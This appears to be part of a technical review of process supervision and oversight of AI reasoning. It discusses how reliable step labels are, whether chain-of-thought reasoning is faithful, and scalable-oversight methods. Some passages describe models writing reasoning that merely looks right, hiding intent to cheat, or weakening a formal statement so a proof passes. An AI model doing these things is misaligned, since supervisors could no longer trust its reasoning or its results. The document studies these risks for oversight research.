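Researchers who use an AI judge to label steps still have to check how often it is right. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, had the model QwQ-32B label 109,664 steps taken by a system that answers questions by searching documents. The researchers labelled 50 of the answers themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. Answers in the dataset average 3.5 steps, so they probably checked about 175 labels. If the researchers accepted steps as often as the model did, kappa would be about 0.65.

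A second audit, by Claude Opus 4.7, covered 500 steps and shows where the agreement comes from.

| Kind of step | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an answer | 91% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 56% | 0.12 |
| All steps | 81% | 0.61 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement on reasoning steps to the difficulty of judging whether a thought adds useful information, and note that these steps make up only 0.5% of their training data. This hardly matters for their system, but it matters a lot for oversight, because the two models agreed little better than chance on the steps that most resemble an argument. Even where the models agreed, they could have made the same mistake, since no person took part in the second audit.

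Gan, Zhang and colleagues checked 450 automatic labels from 150 examples and corrected 46, or 10.2%. The true error rate may be higher, because the reviewers started from the existing labels and could easily let a doubtful one stand. Their trained PRM matched the corrected labels on 77.1% of steps. Its other reported scores imply that it accepted about a quarter of the bad steps.

The two audits can't establish which labelling method is better. They cover different tasks, and *PRO-Step* counts a step as bad unless it contributes something, so a true statement that repeats the question would fail. Both audits are also small compared with the datasets they assess, but each gives a rough error rate that the automatic methods could not have produced alone.

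### How label noise limits each use

Human labels are now one of several options for training data. They still help a PRM locate errors, at least when combined with outcome labels, but they add little when the goal is to choose a good answer. They are harder to replace in evaluation. ProcessBench's human labels provided evidence that both the unsupervised PRM and the reasoning-state method worked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the final evaluation is circular if it uses an AI judge from the same family as the one that supplied the training reward.

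Errors in the labels affect these uses differently. Suppose 10% of the labels in a training set are wrong at random. A PRM that fits them perfectly gives every sound step a score of 0.9 instead of 1, and more data of the same quality won't change that. It still scores sound steps higher than bad ones. But if the developer multiplies the scores, a flawless three-step solution gets 0.73 and a flawless ten-step solution only 0.35, so the noise worsens the bias against long solutions. Taking the minimum gives both 0.9. Changing how the scores are combined doesn't correct systematic errors, however. If annotators regularly reject correct steps that are hard to check, as PRM800K's annotators were instructed to do, the PRM learns to reject such steps too.

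In a test set, noise limits how high a good checker can score. If a share e of two-way labels is wrong and the checker's own mistakes are unrelated to them, a checker with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%, and checkers that are really 95% and 90% accurate score 86% and 82%. They are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from five points to four. The ranking can reverse if a checker shares the annotators' mistakes. A checker that copied all of them would score 100%, ten points above the perfect checker, while being right only 90% of the time.

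Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels, particularly for olympiad problems. A few bad labels hardly mattered when typical PRMs scored around 30. But when a checker scores 90 or more, some of its remaining "errors" may be cases where it is right and the experts were wrong, so someone would have to re-examine each disagreement. This is more feasible for ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions, than for PRM800K, a training set of about 75,000. A developer with a limited budget for careful human labelling would probably get more from using it on the test set.

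## Whether the annotated steps are the ones the model used

A step label records whether a step is correct, not whether it affected the model's answer, so annotators can all approve a step that had no effect. A language model computes each new word from all the text so far, including the question, so it can use information from the question in its answer without relying on the steps in between. A step can also be redundant. If a model answering the question about Aristotle's laptop writes twice that he died in 322 BC, it could still compare the dates with either sentence removed.

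In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) describe an AI system that concludes that cholesterol crystals have blocked a patient's small blood vessels. One of its steps notes a high count of one type of white blood cell. A doctor could check this against the blood test and mark the step correct. But when Basu and Chakraborty deleted single steps from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on 486 medical questions, the answer changed less than 2% of the time.

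Annotators could also mark which steps were necessary, but *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) points out that people's judgements of necessity are often subjective, especially when a problem has several valid solutions. PRM800K's labellers made a similar judgement when they assessed whether a step made progress, but a step can make progress towards the solution even if the model did not use it.

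### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Researchers test whether a model used a step by removing it, putting a mistake in it, or cutting the reasoning off at that point, and then checking whether the model's answer changes.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much each step changes the chance of the answer that the model eventually gave:

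advantage of step t = P(same answer | steps 1 to t) − P(same answer | steps 1 to t − 1)

The probability of a correct answer after each step is estimated from 50 sampled continuations, much as Math-Shepherd labels steps. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice checks for a mistake. The first check has no effect, while the second finds a sign error and raises the probability from about 52% to 94%. The two checks look equally important in the text. In solutions by a small model, fewer than 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

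Studies using other methods also find that few steps matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps influences the final answer, and that these are mixed with steps that merely look like reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that most steps can be removed, including some that appear significant. Both studies are mainly about mathematics.

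A step with an advantage of zero isn't always dispensable. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a long logical expression that it can reliably solve. The model would compute each part correctly however often it started again, so writing down a correct part doesn't raise its chance of success. A wrong value in the same place might still change the answer. The two tests, inserting a mistake and measuring the advantage, can therefore give opposite results for the same step.

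The format of a solution can also make its late steps look more important than they are. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put mistakes in the last third of written solutions to grade-school problems and asked a 3-billion-parameter model for the answer. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia deleted that line and kept all the reasoning, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. This problem is smaller in larger models, and a 32-billion-parameter model followed a wrong final line after correct reasoning only about 1% of the time.

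Another difficulty is that a test may count a missing answer as a changed one. In Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of 16 models, removing one sentence of a model's reasoning changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but rarely changed those of most general-purpose models. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. However, when o4-mini had to say whether a film review was positive or negative from a single step of its reasoning, it recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing would have achieved about 50%. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer, and the test would count these as changes. This problem doesn't affect the results for models that kept the same answer.

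A different kind of test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of such cases, whereas an earlier study had found 39%. The higher figure is probably due to more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its faithfulness score unless they know the details of the test.

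### When the written reasoning carries the answer

In September 2026, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reported that the effect of a step depends heavily on how hard the problem is for the model. They took solutions with correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. A continuation can end in three ways:

- error propagation, where the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer
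- self-correction, where the model shows that it has noticed the mistake and recovers
- silent bypass, where the model reaches the right answer as if the mistake weren't there

With Google's Gemma-2-9B, errors propagated in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). But Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others, so they ran the missing combinations of task and error type to separate the two effects.

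| Kind of alteration | Errors propagated, grade-school problems | Errors propagated, multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With both kinds of alteration, errors propagated more often on the harder task. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for only 0.8%, though the right-hand column shows that the kind can matter a great deal on a particular task. Their cleanest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format stays the same and propagation ranges from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

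An AI judge had sorted many of the continuations, so Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of them without seeing the automatic labels. The two annotators agreed on 97.4%, with a kappa of 0.93, and always agreed on whether an error had propagated. Their consensus matched the automatic labels on 96.2% of continuations when the labels only had to show whether an error had propagated, but on only 76.0% when they also had to separate self-correction from bypass.

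Most of the mismatches were continuations automatically labeled "self-correction" that both annotators read as silent bypass, because the model had carried on without any sign of noticing the mistake. These made up 86 of the 119 continuations with that label. The automatic labels therefore made the reasoning look more transparent to a supervisor than it was, since only self-correction leaves a visible record.

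The annotators also reclassified 14 of 35 examples from BIG-Bench Hard from error propagation to bypass, because the scoring program had failed to recognise correct answers given as words or letters. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sources, the propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard was 24% under the human labels, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The 24% rate is still higher than the 15% for MMLU and zero for grade-school problems, but the sample is small and the trend is weaker than in the original figures.

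The models were also small. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise with difficulty, but a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed no steady rise. The best evidence on larger models comes from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They could read the final answer from the models' internal activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. On hard science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote.

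Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why some tasks require written steps in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutions. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces the next piece of text, so a longer sequence has to use the written text as working memory. The researchers caution that the text may contain only part of the reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written steps as models learn to do more internally.

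Human annotators agree most on step labels for easy problems, where the model may not need those steps. The steps matter more on hard problems, but experts label them less consistently. Checking the final answer isn't a reliable way to tell whether the model used the labelled steps, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

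### Whether readers can see which steps matter

Jia and Mu's annotators could agree because they could see what happened after the experiment altered the step. A supervisor usually has only the original text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell from the text which earlier step a later one depends on.

In one study, researchers removed sentences one at a time from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems, and had the model rewrite a later sentence, the target. If the target's meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence. Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then each answered 50 questions about which sentence's removal would change the target. Each question had four options, only one of them correct, and showed how the changed target would begin.

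Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only 40% of the time, so people can agree about how a piece of reasoning works and still be wrong.

The test may be stricter than a supervisor needs. In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that gives this distance seems the natural choice, but the correct one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model started a different sentence without it. The distance was also in the question, so the model could still get it from there if the earlier mention was removed. Participants failed to predict what the model would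 write next, which isn't quite the same as failing to see which facts support the answer. The problems were also easy, and models depend least on their written steps in easy problems. The result also depends on the model, since accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance.

AI judges have a similar difficulty. Du and colleagues trained models to predict which steps change the chance of the final answer, then looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps actually changed that chance, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with correct answers. An incorrect final step is probably easier to spot than the step that made a correct solution possible.

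### Answering the parts separately

If readers can't tell which steps a model used, a developer can try to control what information reaches each step. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using a method they call factored decomposition. The model splits a question into sub-questions, then answers each one in a separate context that doesn't include the original question. It inserts those answers into any later sub-questions that need them. At the end, it sees the original question with all the sub-answers and gives a final answer.

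For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model looks up each date in a separate context. If the user has suggested that Paramore came first, the suggestion can't influence either date, because neither context contains it.

The comparison covered 1,200 questions from four datasets, including StrategyQA. "One context" means the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single text.

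| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column shows that the sub-question format isn't enough. It made answers depend more on the written steps, but the user's suggestion lowered accuracy even more than with ordinary reasoning. Separate contexts improved both measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. If the answer depends more on each step, a mistake in one step is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

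In a second test, where the correct option in every worked example was "A", the methods hardly differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used only one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation. They chose 14 example questions and edited some of the worked reasoning, but the model wrote all the decompositions in the test.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on recent reasoning models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested question decomposition on nine newer models, but measured accuracy and reliability instead of faithfulness. The accuracy gains shrank in the most capable models. Disagreement between a model's answers with and without decomposition often indicated an error, so a supervisor could use it as a warning. The closest follow-up on faithfulness is *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which describes ways to make information reach the answer through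 the written reasoning instead of directly from the question. These methods improved faithfulness scores and made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the text.

### Training a model to write approved steps

Researchers disagree about whether to reward a model for writing steps that people approve of. Stuhlmüller and Byun's case for building systems from steps that people understand is one argument in favour. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision could make models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

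Korbak and colleagues also give the main argument against process supervision. When developers reward only final answers, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Once developers reward the steps, the model can earn the reward by writing steps that look right, whether or not they produced the answer. They cite experiments suggesting that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful, but say the trade-off needs more research. They would accept a small loss of faithfulness if process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment.

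Developers also can't assume that reasoning will stay informative if they leave it unsupervised. Korbak and colleagues warn that long training on outcomes may cause the text to drift away from readable language. *RFEval* (2026) found that adding reinforcement learning on verifiable answers to models that had learned from worked examples consistently made their reasoning less faithful in the two model families it compared.

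The two sides are partly concerned with different properties. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Step labels can reward legibility, but they are much worse at rewarding coverage because an annotator can't see what the model left out. Process supervision could therefore improve legibility while reducing coverage.

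The risk also depends on how developers use the labels. Rewarding the model for each approved step changes how it writes. Testing the model with the labels, or using a PRM to choose among finished solutions, doesn't, unless the developer then trains on the results. A developer who rewards approved steps could alter steps in the model's solutions before and after training and compare how often the answer changes. If annotators approve more steps after training but altering them changes fewer answers, the steps may have become less informative. But a model that has simply improved will also depend less on its steps, so the comparison has to use problems that are as hard for the model after training as before.

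## Labelling work that annotators could not do themselves

A supervisor needs step labels most when the work is too hard to judge unaided, which is also when people have the most trouble supplying them. In ProcessBench, expert annotators agreed less as problems got harder, even though they had reference solutions. Annotators have since labelled longer material, including olympiad proofs and the records of AI agents. They increasingly use machine help, which changes what their agreement means.

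### Grading olympiad proofs

A solution can give the right answer without proving it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for every increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 did not rule out functions of other forms, so its proof would earn little or no credit in a competition.

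Finding gaps like this is slow. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average they spent 90 minutes grading each response and 63 minutes reviewing it, and the longest took up to four hours. That is about 16 minutes per step, compared with the 30 seconds or so that PRM800K's instructions allowed. The strict standard accounts for some of the time, because when a model writes that a second case follows by a similar argument, the annotator has to work out that argument and confirm it holds. Three rounds of review resolved the disagreements, so the published labels don't show how often annotators initially disagreed.

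The 13 judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) worked much faster. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs, about 14 per judge per day, marking each whole proof correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of the proofs were correct, kappa is about 0.80, which is high for such difficult material.

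Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges make independent mistakes and are equally reliable on good and bad proofs. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If judges' only mistakes were accepting faulty proofs, each would accept about 8% of them. The figure would be higher if judges tended to overlook the same errors. The judges also got little warning from the solutions, since only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect ones included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

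Graders agree less when they also have to decide how much an error matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, matching each error to a deduction in that problem's marking scheme. Two experts grading out of 7 gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76.

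Luong and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of noise in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded proofs, by merging the grades into four classes: 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0. They say that graders usually give consistent scores to olympiad solutions, most of which fall near the top or bottom of the scale. But two of the class boundaries are also near the ends of the scale, between 7 and 6 and between 1 and 0, so a one-point difference between graders can still change the class.

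A grade and a set of step labels can also give different impressions of the same proof. In another of Luong and colleagues' examples, a model found an unusual solution that relied on a lemma that was false as written. Adding one missing condition repaired the lemma, and a human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7. Under the rules of Hard2Verify, the lemma and every step derived from it would count as incorrect, so the labels would not reflect how close the approach came to working.

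By 2025, AI graders were already about as reliable as these judges. GPT-5 matched the verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus 89.3% of the time, close to the rate at which two judges agreed. With a reference solution, it did about the same (89.0%), though it may have seen some of the solutions in training. The ProcessBench experts, by contrast, had hesitated without a reference solution. Some of the corpus's verdicts are wrong, so it can't be used to measure how far a newer model surpasses the people who labelled it.

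### Letting software check the steps

Competition problems have known solutions to compare a proof with, but a new theorem may not. Mathematicians can avoid labelling the steps of a proof by writing it in a formal language such as Lean. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and an argument, and a program called the kernel checks that every step of the argument follows by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the file, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms, even if the argument is long and no one has read it.

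In 2025, AI could write formal proofs, which can be checked without judges, for only a minority of the problems it could solve. On 114 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best model trained to write formal proofs solved fewer than 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% in ordinary mathematical language. Only people or other models could check the proofs written in ordinary language.

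AI systems have since produced formal proofs of major new results. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. In his post that month, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean proof settled whether the steps were correct, so no panel of experts had to label them. The simpler proofs were still useful because a machine-checked proof may not help people understand why the result is true.

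People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A theorem about all objects with certain properties is trivially true if no object has them. A formal statement about 3-SAT also depends on definitions of an algorithm and its running time. If arithmetic on numbers of any length counted as a single step, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would exist without refuting the hypothesis computer scientists had in mind.

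Someone also has to check that the file doesn't include the hard part as an assumption. These checks are usually much shorter than checking the proof, but they are important if the same AI writes both the statement and the argument, because making the statement easier is one way to get a proof accepted. A supervisor can reduce this risk by settling the statement before the AI writes the proof. Two people can also formalise the question separately and ask for a Lean proof that their versions are equivalent. This comparison is much firmer than any that researchers have for written decompositions, although both people could still have misunderstood the original question in the same way.

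Machine checking is a very good substitute for step labels when people can state the goal exactly. It doesn't help much with judging whether a transit plan suits a city or whether an experiment on one model is evidence about another, because nobody knows how to write those questions as formal statements.

### Finding the step that made an agent fail

AI agents carry out tasks by searching the web, running programs and passing work to one another. The record of their work may contain many mistakes, only some of which affect the outcome. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the Who&When dataset by having three experts on AI agents identify the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures.

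They define a decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the run in which a correct action replaces the one at step t and the later actions adjust accordingly. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The annotator labels the earliest qualifying step, and so has to judge both what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

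Zhang and colleagues' rule for choosing which mistake to label is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose an agent searches for the wrong company at step 3, corrects this at step 5, then misreads a figure at step 12 and gives a wrong answer. Step 12 seems to be the cause. But Zhang and colleagues say that after a mistake is corrected, the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 3 would also repair step 12, and step 3 would get the label because it is earlier. They also told annotators to choose the most serious mistakes, which points back to step 12. Two careful annotators could therefore agree on everything the agent did and still label different steps.

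The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the task, about 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had failed to find something online, the experts sometimes had to visit the websites to check whether the information was there. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed. Each expert then reviewed another's annotations. The final consensus can hide cases where the record supports more than one answer.

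In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with experience of coding agents separately labelled 200 agent records for 11 kinds of defect. A third person settled their disagreements. The table shows the two annotators' agreement before this step, for six of the defects.

| Defect | What the annotator looks for | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate step | a repeated action when nothing relevant has changed | 89% | 0.77 |
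| Long chain | a run that keeps growing without consolidating its progress | 88% | 0.75 |
| Dead step | an action whose result affects nothing later | 86% | 0.72 |
| Context coupling | parts of the system that share too much to be separated | 78% | 0.55 |
| Wrapper workflow | a layer that passes work along without adding anything | 76% | 0.52 |
| Weak tool | a suitable tool that the model seldom finds or uses | 74% | 0.47 |

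He et al. conclude that people agree more about defects they can observe locally than about structural ones. Even local defects require some judgement, because rerunning a test is sensible after an edit but wasteful if nothing has changed. "Long chain" is a partial exception, since it concerns the whole run and still has a kappa of 0.75. Another possible explanation is that annotators agree about what they can see in the record but disagree when they have to imagine how a better system would have been built.

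The gap may be larger than it appears from the kappas. The automatic detector's results imply that only about 18% of the records had a weak tool. If the two annotators marked this defect about that often, raw agreement of 74% would give a kappa well below 0.47. The detector also did worst on weak tools, with an F1 score of 0.53 compared with 0.85 for duplicate steps. This may be because the defect is hard to detect, the human labels are inconsistent, or both.

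A supervisor of AI agents would usually want to know about structural problems as well as repeated actions. If the agents' division of work is badly designed, correcting individual steps will not prevent the next failure. A supervisor who relies on the labels that are easiest to collect consistently could therefore focus on the less important defects.

### Sending people to the disputed cases

AI models can save annotators time by labelling everything first, so that people review the cases where the models disagree. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,872 pieces of reasoning about sound recordings, containing 23,497 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus labelled the steps, and the more they disagreed about a piece, the more human attention it received.

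When the models disagreed slightly, two people labelled the reasoning separately and a third settled any differences. If all three gave different labels, Zhao and colleagues discarded the reasoning. They treated larger disagreements the same way, after removing badly written or badly divided reasoning. When the models agreed completely, people checked only a random sample of 200 pieces of reasoning. Two reviewers agreed on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time, and on their type more than 85% of the time.

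The method relies on the models seldom making the same mistake, so Zhao and colleagues chose models from different companies. Suppose that there are only two possible labels and each model labels 90% of steps correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of steps, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong on 5% of steps, and about 5.6% of the agreed labels are wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, a wrong label would appear in 29% of six-step pieces on which the models agreed throughout when errors are shared, compared with 7% when they are independent. Yet models with shared errors would agree more often, so fewer cases would reach a person.

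The spot check meant to catch this found 95% agreement between the two reviewers, which doesn't by itself show how often the models were right. If both reviewers start from the same machine labels, as the physicians did in MedPRMBench, they are also more likely to overlook the same mistake. A better test would have people label some of the agreed cases without seeing the machine's labels. This costs more, but it would also measure how often people and models share an error, at least where people can hear what the models missed.

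### Showing graders a list of possible errors

A model can write a critique instead of proposing a label, and leave the verdict to a person. Dekoninck and colleagues began showing their judges summaries by o4-mini after the judges had graded several hundred proofs. The summaries pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at finding errors.

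A critique helps only if the judge can tell real errors from false alarms. This is often easier than finding the errors, but a judge who can't follow the proof may not be able to evaluate the objections either. The judge also has to keep looking for errors the critique doesn't mention. Two judges who read the same critique will tend to examine the same places, so they may agree more often both because they find more real errors and because they miss the same errors that the critique left out.

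Dekoninck and colleagues checked for bias by comparing the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after they introduced the summaries. Agreement didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that judges weren't simply adopting the model's opinion, but it doesn't show whether two judges had become more likely to miss the same error. To test that, the researchers would have to give some pairs of judges the same summary and other pairs none, then check their verdicts against a more careful reading.

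The choice of critic also matters. The critic, o4-mini, wrote some of the proofs and judged these correctly only 81.3% of the time, a lower rate than for proofs by the three other models in the comparison. Dekoninck and colleagues left the summaries out of the experiments in which o4-mini selected the best of several proofs, so that its mistakes wouldn't affect both the selection and the human verdict.

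Hard2Verify raises a similar issue. Its annotators could use language models, the internet and mathematical software, and Pandit and colleagues then used the labels to test language models. If an annotator accepted a model's mistaken explanation, a tested model that made the same mistake would get credit for it. More detailed records of how annotators used these tools would help readers judge how much this matters.

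### Asking experts only what they can rule out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each expert only whether the answer lies in their own field. A heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

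Suppose there are 400 patients, each with one of four diseases, and a different specialist for each disease. An AI system diagnoses every patient. For each patient, a program picks one of the four specialists at random, who says whether the patient has the disease they specialise in. On average, the answer is yes for 100 patients, which identifies their disease, and no for the other 300, which rules out one disease for each.

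Suppose that in 30 of those 300 cases, the AI chose the disease that the specialist ruled out. Some of its other 270 answers may also be wrong, because each patient has three wrong diseases and the specialist ruled out only one. The specialist was chosen at random, so each wrong disease was equally likely to be the one ruled out. The 30 known mistakes are therefore about a third of the total, which must be around 90. The AI's estimated accuracy is 210 out of 300, or 70%.

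In general, with K options and a share q of cases in which the AI avoids the option that was ruled out,

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here K is 4 and q is 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, and nobody had to know the right diagnosis in any of the 300 cases.

However, each "no" carries less information than a full answer. To estimate an accuracy A equally precisely, the supervisor needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, or 3.9 times as many in this example. The 300 "no" answers are therefore about as informative as 78 full diagnoses, and they give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of answer. If the AI was right for 70 of the 100 patients whose disease a specialist confirmed, using all 400 answers reduces the margin to about 7 points. With ten possible diseases instead of four, it would take more than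 12 "no" answers to match the information in one full diagnosis.

The method depends on the specialists being right about their own fields. Suppose that in 5% of the 300 cases the specialist ruled out the correct disease, and that the AI was as accurate in those cases as in the rest. The AI would then match the ruled-out disease in about 39 cases instead of 30, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%. The formula multiplies the specialists' errors, so a small error rate causes a larger error in the estimate.

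The specialist also has to be chosen at random. Under ordinary referrals, doctors would send each patient to a specialist whose field seemed likely. The specialists would then rule out plausible wrong diagnoses, which the AI is also more likely to make, so the estimate would probably be too low. And each case must have exactly one answer that belongs to exactly one field, which excludes diseases that affect both the heart and the lungs and diseases missing from the list.

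In partitioned supervision, each specialist answers alone and usually only one sees each case, so annotators don't have a common source of mistakes as they do with shared critiques or proposed labels. This also means nobody can measure agreement unless a second specialist from the same field answers some of the same questions. Specialists may still share a mistaken belief from their training, and an AI that learned from the same textbooks may share it too. If a heart specialist and the AI both mistake an unusual heart condition for a lung disease, the specialist rules out heart disease and the AI's wrong answer counts in its favour.

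Yin and colleagues also used their estimate as a signal for automatically designing AI agents, and found that this improved performance, so training doesn't always require full answers. However, the method estimates how often a system is right across many cases. It can't show whether a particular answer is correct if no specialist has ruled it out. A supervisor deciding about one patient, or one step in an argument, still needs someone or something that can judge that case.
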